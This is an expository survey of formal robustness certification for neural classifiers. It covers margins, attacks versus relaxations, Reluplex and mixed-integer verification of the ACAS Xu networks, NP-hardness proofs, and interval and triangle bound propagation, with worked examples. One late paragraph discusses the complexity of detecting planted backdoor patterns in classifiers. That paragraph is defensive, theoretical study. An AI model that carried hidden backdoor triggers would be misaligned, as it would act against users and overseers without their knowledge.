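# Formal worst-case certification of neural classifiers with yes/no outputs

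## What a worst-case certificate for a yes/no classifier says

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two groups, such as spam and ordinary mail, or harmful and harmless software. A neural network does this by computing a score from the input and comparing it with a fixed threshold. The answer is yes if the score is above the threshold and no otherwise. Around 2013, researchers showed that tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can move the score of an otherwise accurate network across its threshold. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Formal certification is the attempt to prove, for one input and a stated set of changes to it, that no adversarial example exists.

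Such a proof covers every point of the set, usually infinitely many, and none outside it. The field now has an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark of 1,080 tasks about small two-output sentence classifiers. In each task, a program has 20 seconds to prove that every point of a 30-dimensional box is classified as "positive", or to find a point that is not.

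### Scores, thresholds and margins

Let s(x) be the score on input x and τ the threshold. If the correct answer for x is no, the margin is m(x) = s(x) − τ. If the correct answer is yes, the margin is m(x) = τ − s(x). In both cases the margin measures how far the score is on the wrong side of the threshold, so the classifier is correct when the margin is negative and wrong when it is positive. A margin of zero is a tie, which certification methods exclude by requiring a strictly negative margin.

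Many networks with two possible answers compute a score for each and pick the answer with the larger score. This is equivalent to using the difference between the two scores as a single score with a threshold of zero. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses this setup, with f(x) = f¹(x) − f²(x) as the margin when the second class is correct.

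A classifier with k classes computes k scores and picks the highest. Each of the k − 1 wrong classes has a margin, which is its score minus the right class's score, and the classifier is correct exactly when every margin is negative. A digit recogniser has nine margins. The largest margin over a set of inputs is the largest of the nine separate maxima, so one can treat each wrong class as its own yes/no problem and certify the example if all nine maxima are negative. Most of the theory therefore needs only the binary case.

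The input region is the set of inputs under study, most often a ball around one example. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, each coordinate may change by at most ε, so every pixel of an image may change a little at once. In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most ε. Image researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and state ε in 255ths, so 8/255 is eight steps of brightness on a 256-level scale.

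A ball is a stand-in for "changes that should not matter", and a rather poor one. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves its meaning alone and moves many pixels far outside any small ball. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat robustness inside such a ball as a necessary condition for robustness in general, and not a sufficient one. (For text, where it is unclear what a small change would even be, choosing the region is a research problem in itself.)

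The exact worst case is the largest margin that any input in the region produces. If it is negative, no input in the region flips the answer. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) formulates it as an optimisation problem that maximises the margin over the input and the value of every neuron, subject to the input lying in the ball and each layer's values following from those of the layer before.

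All this assumes that someone has labelled the example. When the classifier is in use, there is no label, so its own answer has to take the place of the correct one. The certificate then guarantees that the answer is constant over the region, but not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that always answers no would get a certificate for every input.

### Attack below, relaxation above

Computing the exact worst case is expensive, so most work relies on two cheaper quantities, one on each side of it.

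An attack is a search. It tries inputs in the region, usually by following the gradient (the direction in which the margin rises fastest), and keeps the worst one it finds. That input is real, so its margin cannot exceed the exact worst case. A relaxation swaps the hard optimisation problem for an easier one over a larger set, which contains everything the network can really do plus some combinations of neuron values that no input produces. The maximum over a larger set can only be the same or higher. Hence, for any attack and any relaxation:

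margin found by the attack ≤ exact worst case ≤ bound from the relaxation

If the attack's margin is positive, the classifier fails on a known input, and if the relaxation's bound is negative, the bound is a certificate. If the margin is negative and the bound is positive, the example is undecided. The relaxation gap is the distance from the exact worst case up to the bound, and a bound is vacuous when this gap is so wide that the bound certifies almost nothing. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes attacks and verification as approaching the same value from two sides.

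*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports all three quantities for real networks. One network misread 1.89% of the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set when the images were unaltered. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, a strong gradient attack made the network fail on 4.11% of the images, and the exact solver found that the true figure was 4.38%. The best earlier relaxation could not rule out failure on 5.82%. The attack therefore missed 27 vulnerable images, and the relaxation left 144 safe ones without a certificate. The gaps were wider on another network, where the attack caused failure on 11.51% of the images and the earlier relaxation could not rule it out on 34.77%. The exact solver, limited to 20 minutes per image, could only narrow the true figure to between 14.36% and 30.81%.

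Before 2018, most proposed defences came with only the left-hand number. Researchers changed the network or its training, ran the known attacks and, when these failed, reported a robust classifier. But a failed attack shows only that one search found no input that fools the network. In their paper on semidefinite relaxations, Raghunathan and colleagues list some defences that later failed. Distillation, which retrains a network on another network's outputs, turned out to be ineffective, and a defence based on transforming test inputs was broken in five days.

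Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, so attacks that relied on gradients failed to find bad inputs that still existed. With better attacks, they defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. Tested without any extra protection, those six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy on attacked inputs. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the output of an attack, held up, but with 47% accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. An ordinary network scores about 95% on clean images from the same collection.

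Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An upper bound on the worst case addresses the defender's task directly. Raghunathan and colleagues add, in their paper on certified defences, that training against an attack lowers an underestimate of the worst case, so it tends to move towards networks on which the underestimate is badly wrong. Training against an upper bound instead favours networks on which the bound is tight, because a loose bound makes a network look worse than it is. The cycle of attacking and patching defences has not produced a general solution since, and Rando and colleagues still describe robustness to small changes within a ball as largely unsolved.

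### Sound, complete, and what certified accuracy counts

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it either certifies each case or finds an input that breaks the classifier. Relaxations are sound because they bound the true worst case from above, but on their own they are usually incomplete. Li and colleagues note that when a relaxation fails to certify an example, the network may be fragile there or the relaxation may be too loose. An exact solver is sound and complete in theory, but under a time limit it leaves some cases unsettled. Tjeng and colleagues observe that it then behaves like an incomplete method, except that it will settle more cases if given more time.

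The competition's scoring roughly shows how the field ranks the two properties. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. Nobody knows the true answer to most of the tasks in advance. When two programs disagree, the organisers require the reported counterexample itself, since anyone can check it by running the network on that one input.

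Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier answers correctly and for which a method also proves that the answer cannot flip. It is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy against a perfect attacker, and it depends on the verifier as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues report that one CIFAR-10 network, trained with recent methods that make certification easier, has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255. A leading complete verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.58%, so the accuracy against a perfect attacker must lie between 66.04% and 72.62%. At ε = 8/255, the same type of network has an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%, with 1.34% undecided. Because so few examples are undecided, the low certified accuracy is mostly due to the network rather than the verifier.

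### Linear classifiers, where the bound is exact

For one kind of classifier there is no gap at all. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, and the correct answer is no. Changing coordinate i by an amount δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. In an ℓ∞ ball δᵢ may be anything from −ε to ε, so the most that coordinate can add is ε|wᵢ|, which it does when δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ. The coordinates move independently, so all of them can do their worst at once:

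worst margin = margin at the centre + ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

A linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1 gives the example x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) a score of 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the margin is −0.7 and the answer is no. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the worst margin within radius ε is −0.7 + 3.5ε. With ε = 0.1 the worst margin is −0.35, reached at the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) with a score of 0.65, and the answer is safe. With ε = 0.3 the worst margin is +0.35, and the input (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) gets a yes with a score of 1.35. The worst margin is zero at ε = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. Below that radius the formula proves that the answer is safe, and above it the worst-case input is a counterexample, so this one line of arithmetic is a complete method.

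For an ℓ2 ball, the same argument works with the Euclidean length of the weight vector (here about 2.29) in place of the sum of absolute values.

The formula also shows why small input changes can shift the score so much. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. The absolute weights sum to 20, so an attacker who can move each input by up to ε = 0.1 can raise the score by 2. If each input instead moved by 0.1 in a random direction, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.06. Testing with random noise would therefore reveal almost nothing about the worst case.

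### Neurons that switch

Most of the certification literature deals with ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values, usually with a constant added, and outputs max(z, 0). The final layer computes the score as another weighted sum, so the max is the only nonlinear operation.

Whether that operation causes trouble depends on the region. If z stays at or below zero for every input in the region, the neuron always outputs 0. If z never falls below zero, the neuron always outputs z. In both cases the neuron is linear on the region, and Tjeng and colleagues call it stable. A neuron is unstable if its z is negative for some inputs in the region and positive for others. For a neuron in the first layer, the linear formula gives the exact range of z. In later layers, z depends on neurons that may themselves be unstable, so a fast method can only compute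 an interval that contains the range, and it will count some stable neurons as possibly unstable.

If all neurons are stable, the whole network is linear on the region and the exact formula above applies. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states more generally that the network reduces to a linear map plus a constant once each unstable neuron is fixed as on or off. But the number of ways to fix them can double with every unstable neuron.

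In practice, most neurons are stable over a small ball. The digit network with the 4.38% failure rate has 4,804 ReLUs, but only about 121 were possibly unstable for an average test image, and the exact solver needed 3.5 seconds per image. A second network with the same layout, trained against attacks instead of a relaxation, had about 546 possibly unstable neurons, and the solver needed 136 seconds per image. So the size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to certify, at least for exact solvers.

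### Two inputs and one neuron

A very small network is enough to separate the methods. It has two inputs, and its score is the larger of them:

s(x) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The function x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. If x₁ is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and the sum is x₁. Otherwise it adds nothing and the sum is x₂. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses this function to prove a limit on relaxations that treat each neuron separately.

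Let the input region be the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5). The neuron's input x₁ − x₂ is 0 at the centre, and its weights 1 and −1 have absolute sum 2, so it ranges over 0 ± 0.5 · 2, from −1 to 1. This makes the neuron unstable. On the smaller ball of radius 0.1 around (0.9, 0.1), x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0.6 to 1, so the neuron is always on and the score is x₁. The linear formula then gives the exact maximum, 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

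The exact maximum score over the full square is also 1. The score equals x₂ where the neuron is off and x₁ where it is on, neither input exceeds 1, and the score reaches 1 at the corner (1, 1). If the threshold is 1.1 and the correct answer is no, the exact worst margin is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the classifier answers no on the entire square.

Starting from (0.3, 0.4), an attack raises x₂ until it reaches the edge and finds a score of 1. This is the true worst case, but the search doesn't prove that no input scores higher. A certificate needs an upper bound on the score below 1.1, so the relaxation gap must be under 0.1. Bounding the two terms separately gives x₂ ≤ 1 and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1, so the score is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose to certify the classifier. No single input can maximize both terms, since the first needs x₂ = 1 and the second needs x₂ = 0.

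## Exact verification and the proof that it is hard, 2017 onwards

Once every unstable neuron is fixed as on or off, the score is a linear function of the input. A computer can quickly find the highest score under one on/off pattern by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear function over a flat-sided region. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k patterns, so in principle, solving one linear program per pattern and keeping the largest result gives the exact maximum.

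Two linear programs are enough to decide the two-input example, since the highest score in each is 1, below the threshold of 1.1. With 300 unstable neurons, the same procedure could require about 10^90 linear programs. The exact methods of 2017 were useful because they avoided solving almost all of these programs.

### Repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. Simplex keeps a set of variables, each with a current value and a permitted range, and linear equations that relate them. The starting values satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their ranges. The algorithm picks a variable that is out of range, moves it back, and shifts other variables so that the equations still hold. This can push another variable out of range, so the process repeats. The search ends when every variable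 is in range, or when one is out of range and no other variable can shift to bring it back, in which case the problem has no solution.

Reluplex extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs. It stores each neuron as two variables, the input z and the output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation. To repair a violation, it changes one variable to match the other, just as simplex moves a variable back into range. It splits the problem into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 only after it has worked on the same neuron five times.

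In the two-input example, we search for an input in the square with a score of at least 0.5. The neuron's input is a = x₁ − x₂, its output is c, and the score is s = x₂ + c. All values start at 0.

1. The score is too low, so Reluplex raises s to 0.5. To keep s = x₂ + c true, it can raise c to 0.5.
2. Now c is 0.5 while a is 0, which violates c = max(a, 0). Reluplex raises a to 0.5.
3. To keep a = x₁ − x₂ true, it raises x₁ to 0.5. Every variable is in range and the ReLU is right, so (0.5, 0) is a solution, found without a split.

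If the target is 1.1, each repair violates another constraint, because no input in the square scores that high. Reluplex then has to split into two cases. If the neuron is off, c = 0 and s = x₂ ≤ 1. If it is on, s = x₁ ≤ 1. Neither case can reach 1.1, which proves that no input in the square can.

Two further techniques avoid most of the work. First, Reluplex keeps tightening the range of each variable, and once a neuron's input can no longer change sign, the neuron needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. Second, when a contradiction stems from an early split, the program drops every later split at once. For speed, Reluplex uses ordinary rounded arithmetic. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error is too large, but this does not guarantee soundness.

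### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers had replaced with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, while earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

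General-purpose solvers did badly on these networks. Katz and colleagues gave five of them four hours for each of eight simple problems, all of which had solutions. Two of them solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per problem.

The real safety properties were much harder:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
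|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and comes from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
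| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |

The counterexample in the fourth row was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The team had already seen signs of it in simulations and planned to retrain the network. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team judged this acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. An exact verifier checks the property as written, and this property was too strict.

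Katz and colleagues also checked ℓ∞ balls around five inputs of one network. Proof time rose steeply with the radius. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. For another, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a counterexample at radius 0.05 and 10 minutes to prove that none exists at 0.025.

### A 0/1 variable for each unstable neuron

Tjeng and colleagues, whose exact error rates for digit classifiers appeared above, handed the problem to a solver for mixed-integer programs. These are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets one such variable, δ, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. In the two-input example, a = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and four inequalities describe the neuron's output c exactly:

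c ≥ a
c ≥ 0
c ≤ a + 1 − δ
c ≤ δ

If δ = 0, the second and fourth lines force c = 0, and the first then requires a ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the first and third lines force c = a, and the second then requires a ≥ 0. Either way, c = max(a, 0). The solver maximises x₂ + c over c, δ and both inputs, and gets the exact worst score of 1. For a general neuron whose input z lies between bounds l and u, the last two lines become c ≤ z − l(1 − δ) and c ≤ uδ.

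The solver searches a tree in which each step fixes one more δ. To discard branches, it lets the remaining δ's take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program and gives a quick upper bound on everything below that point. The tightness of this bound depends heavily on l and u. If the range of a is set to −100 and 100, the encoding stays exact, but the bound on the score rises to 51 and the solver can't discard any branches.

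Most of the method's speed therefore comes from work done before the main search. Tjeng and colleagues first compute a rough range for each neuron with interval arithmetic. If this fixes the sign of z, the neuron is stable and needs no δ. Otherwise they solve small linear programs to refine the range. On the 4,804-ReLU digit network from the first section, the full method took 3.5 seconds per image, and the typical image needed no branching. Skipping the interval step and going straight to the linear programs raised the time to 7.8 seconds. Computing the ranges over all possible images instead of the ball around one image raised it to 58 seconds. Replacing l and u with a symmetric range, −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u, raised it to 4,598 seconds, or about 77 minutes.

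The largest MNIST network tested had 48,064 ReLUs, of which about 312 were possibly unstable for an average image. The solver took 46 seconds per image and settled all but one of the 10,000 test images, so the failure rate is either 2.73% or 2.74%. The method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that flips an answer.

Their biggest network, with 107,496 neurons, classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the solver left only 0.31% of the images undecided at ε = 8/255. But this network, which its designers had trained to be easy to certify, misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered photographs. Size alone did not determine the difficulty, since the solver had more trouble with the 500-neuron digit network, whose failure rate it could only narrow to a wide interval. About 298 of that network's neurons were possibly unstable per image, and the solver ran out of time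 on roughly one image in six.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is hard for any algorithm. Their argument uses the class NP, which contains the yes/no questions whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other question in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for every question in NP, and NP would equal P, the class of questions that computers can answer quickly.

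Deciding whether some input in the region flips the answer is NP-complete, but the first proof, by Katz and colleagues, was flawed. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in both the proof of membership in NP and the proof of NP-hardness. To show membership, Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as evidence, without showing that its coordinates can always be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the neurons. Given the pattern, one linear program finds a counterexample or shows that this pattern has none.

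The other half has to translate a known NP-complete question into a question about networks. The usual choice is 3-SAT. It starts from n variables, each true or false, and m clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. The network's inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The difficulty is that inputs can also be fractions. Katz and colleagues added neurons intended to keep every input close to 0 or 1, but their test also lets through every value in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired it, and their simplest version needs only one hidden layer. For inputs between 0 and 1, the score is

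s(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. The numbers v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the values of the clause's three terms, where "Xᵢ" has the value xᵢ and "not Xᵢ" has the value 1 − xᵢ. Since |xᵢ − ½| = ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + ReLU(½ − xᵢ), the hidden layer has 2n + m ReLUs.

The first sum is at most n/2, and reaches n/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. At such inputs, each clause subtracts 1 if all three of its terms are false, and 0 otherwise. An assignment that makes every clause true therefore gives a total of n/2.

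Fractional inputs cannot make up for a false clause. Suppose that rounding each input to 0 or 1 makes a clause with three different variables false. Each of the clause's three terms then equals the distance between its input and the rounded value. These distances reduce the clause's penalty, but they reduce the first sum by at least as much. So if no assignment satisfies every clause, no input gives a score above n/2 − 1.

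The threshold is n/2 − ½, and the correct answer is no. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, some input scores n/2 and flips the answer to yes. If it has none, every input scores at least ½ below the threshold, so a certificate exists. For the single clause above, n = 3 and the threshold is 1. The input (0, 0, 1) makes the clause false and scores 0.5, while (1, 0, 1) makes it true and scores 1.5. So a program that always found the exact answer quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

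Certifying a network means deciding whether every input keeps the answer, which is the opposite of deciding whether a counterexample exists. It is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. A counterexample is short evidence that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows a form of short evidence that exists for every safe network.

The construction also limits how tight fast relaxations can be. In each network it produces, the highest score is either at least n/2 or at most n/2 − 1, so an upper bound that was always less than 1 above the exact maximum would distinguish the two cases. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time relaxation therefore has a gap of 1 or more on at least one of these networks, even though no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.

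All of this assumes that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the repaired proof, extends the result to networks that use only ReLUs and shows that the problem remains in NP for any piecewise-linear activation function.

### Approximate radii are hard too

Instead of fixing a radius, one can look for the smallest change that flips the answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that even approximating the size of this change is hard in general when it is measured in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a safe radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one for every network with n neurons. This factor is about 9 when n is 10,000.

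Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Each set becomes an input of the network, and each element becomes a neuron connected to the inputs for the sets that contain it. All inputs start at 0, and choosing a set means raising its input to 1, which adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance. The score turns positive only if the chosen sets cover every element. The smallest change that flips the answer therefore corresponds to the smallest cover, and complexity theorists already knew that approximating the smallest cover within that factor is NP-hard.

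The theorem shows that no fast method is guaranteed to come close to the true radius on every network, though one may well do so on a given network.

### One layer, few inputs, narrow networks

Several later results show that exact verification remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange's construction needs only one hidden layer and one output, and they showed that the problem stays NP-complete even if all weights and constants come from just three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Limiting the number of ReLUs does help. With at most k of them, there are at most 2^k linear programs to solve, which is a fixed number if k is fixed.

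Simplifying the shape of the input region does not make verification easy either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output over every input region that contains a full-dimensional ball, however small. They conclude that the difficulty lies in the ReLU layer itself.

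Restricting the number of inputs is more promising, since many control systems have only a few. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons divides its input space into at most roughly n^(hd) pieces on which it is linear, and a program can check each one. This takes polynomial time for fixed d and h, but the exponent is hd. The aircraft networks have five inputs and six hidden layers averaging 50 neurons, so the upper bound is about 50^30, or 10^51, pieces.

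Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that the number of inputs cannot be moved out of the exponent into a separate factor of the running time. Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP and holds that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this assumption, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method.

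The proof encodes a graph search in a network with only k inputs. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the search is for k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. Each input corresponds to a colour, and its value stands for a node of that colour. Groups of three ReLUs form narrow spikes that add 1 to the score for each input that equals a node's number, and 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of two joined nodes' numbers. The proof numbers the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum. The highest score is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k nodes exist, and at least 1 lower if they don't. Froese and colleagues also proved that a single input is enough for NP-hardness if the number of layers may grow, and that approximating the maximum score within any constant factor is NP-hard.

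Verification can be hard even for narrow networks when a program feeds their output back in as input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that certifying ReLU networks four neurons wide is coNP-complete when the number of rounds counts towards the size of the problem, and that approximating their worst output to within less than a quarter is NP-hard. With no limit on the number of rounds, the approximation is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. Similar hardness results hold at width six for the common smooth activation functions.

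Other questions about the same classifier are harder still. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) considered backdoors, where an attacker who supplied the training data has planted a pattern that forces a chosen answer on every input containing it. Deciding whether such a pattern exists requires a search over patterns and, for each one, a check over all inputs. If the pattern comes from a finite alphabet, the problem is one level above robustness certification in the polynomial hierarchy. If these levels are distinct, as is widely believed, polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier cannot settle it. Wurm also examined uncertain weights, as when a hardware fault alters a stored number. Verification is then thought to be harder than any problem in NP, even for a network with no ReLUs, because unknown weights multiply unknown neuron values.

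### The worst network and the typical one

These theorems concern the hardest network of each size, which someone has to build on purpose. Its difficulty might depend on exact coincidences between weights that a little noise would destroy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) rules this out for one kind of noise. An adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and constant then receives an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1/2,048. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time on the noisy copies of every such network.

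The proof starts from formulas that either have a satisfying assignment or violate at least a tenth of their m clauses under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. In the matching network, the worst score is at least m/60 above or below the threshold. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but it is smaller and changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). The hardness therefore does not depend on precisely chosen weights. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

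The experiments of 2017 suggest that many verification problems are much easier than the worst case. The 312 unstable neurons of the large MNIST network allow up to 10^94 activation patterns per image, yet the solver needed less than a minute on average. The 41 proofs for the first aircraft property took about 1.5 million splits in total, while a single network has 2^300 patterns.

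## Linear relaxations and bound propagation, 2017 to 2019

The solver of Tjeng and colleagues prunes its search tree with quick upper bounds, which it computes by letting the on/off variables take fractional values. Sometimes the first bound is already below the threshold, so no search is needed. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups dropped the search and worked only on the bound. Their methods are sound but incomplete, and all run in polynomial time.

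### Intervals

The cheapest method keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit on its value, and computes them layer by layer from the input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, state the rule in terms of the centre μ and the radius r of each interval. For an affine layer, which computes Wx + b, the new centres and radii are

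μ′ = Wμ + b
r′ = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This is the exact formula for a linear classifier, applied to every neuron in the layer. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the two-input example, the rule gives the bound of 2 from the first section, so intervals cannot certify that classifier.

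Intervals lose information even without a ReLU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But the interval rule uses only the separate ranges of y₁ and y₂, each from −2 to 2, so it bounds their sum between −4 and 4.

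Gowal and colleagues remove one such loss of precision at the end of the network by subtracting the two rows of weights before computing the bound. Suppose the wrong class has the score 2h and the right class 2h + 1, where h is a hidden neuron between 0 and 1. The margin, the wrong score minus the right one, is always −1. Bounding the scores separately gives at most 2 for the wrong class and at least 1 for the right class, so the bound on the margin is +1. Subtracting the weights first cancels h and gives the exact bound, −1.

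### The triangle

The next step up keeps the link between a neuron's input z and its output c. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the ReLU has two straight pieces, running from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with these three corners:

c ≥ 0
c ≥ z
c ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Ehlers (2017) used these inequalities inside an exact solver in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, and Wong and Kolter (2017) used them on their own in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) point out in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that no relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be tighter.

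The mixed-integer encoding also reduces to the triangle when δ can take any value between 0 and 1. The encoding has two upper limits on the output: c ≤ uδ, which rises with δ, and c ≤ z − l(1 − δ), which falls with δ because l is negative. The output can therefore be largest where the two limits meet, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Both limits then equal u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the top edge of the triangle. The other two inequalities, c ≥ 0 and c ≥ z, do not involve δ and stay the same.

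In the two-input example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the top edge is c ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The score x₂ + c is then at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). At that corner the real neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.5. The bound improves from 2 to 1.5, which is still above the threshold.

The error of the triangle is largest at z = 0, where the top edge lies −lu/(u − l) above the ReLU. For a given width of input range, this error is largest when the range is centred on zero and small when the neuron is almost always on. A wider range can therefore have a smaller error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with the input range −2 to 18, whose error is at most 1.8, with one with the range −4 to 4, whose error reaches 2.

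The triangles and affine layers of a whole network together form one linear program, with variables for the inputs and every neuron. Setting it up requires the limits l and u of each unstable neuron. Like Tjeng and colleagues, Ehlers started from interval arithmetic and narrowed the limits with small linear programs. Narrower limits give smaller triangles, and one can repeat the process.

These computations are slow. In experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues on digit-classification networks with 350 to 500 hidden neurons, a linear program with precomputed interval bounds took about five minutes per example on a four-core processor.

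### Any feasible dual point is a bound

Wong and Kolter avoided the solver by using the dual of the linear program. Their method multiplies each constraint by a non-negative number and adds the results so that the score appears on the left-hand side. In the two-input example, the multipliers are 1 for the top edge c ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and ½ each for x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1. The x₁ terms cancel, and the sum is x₂ + c ≤ 1.5.

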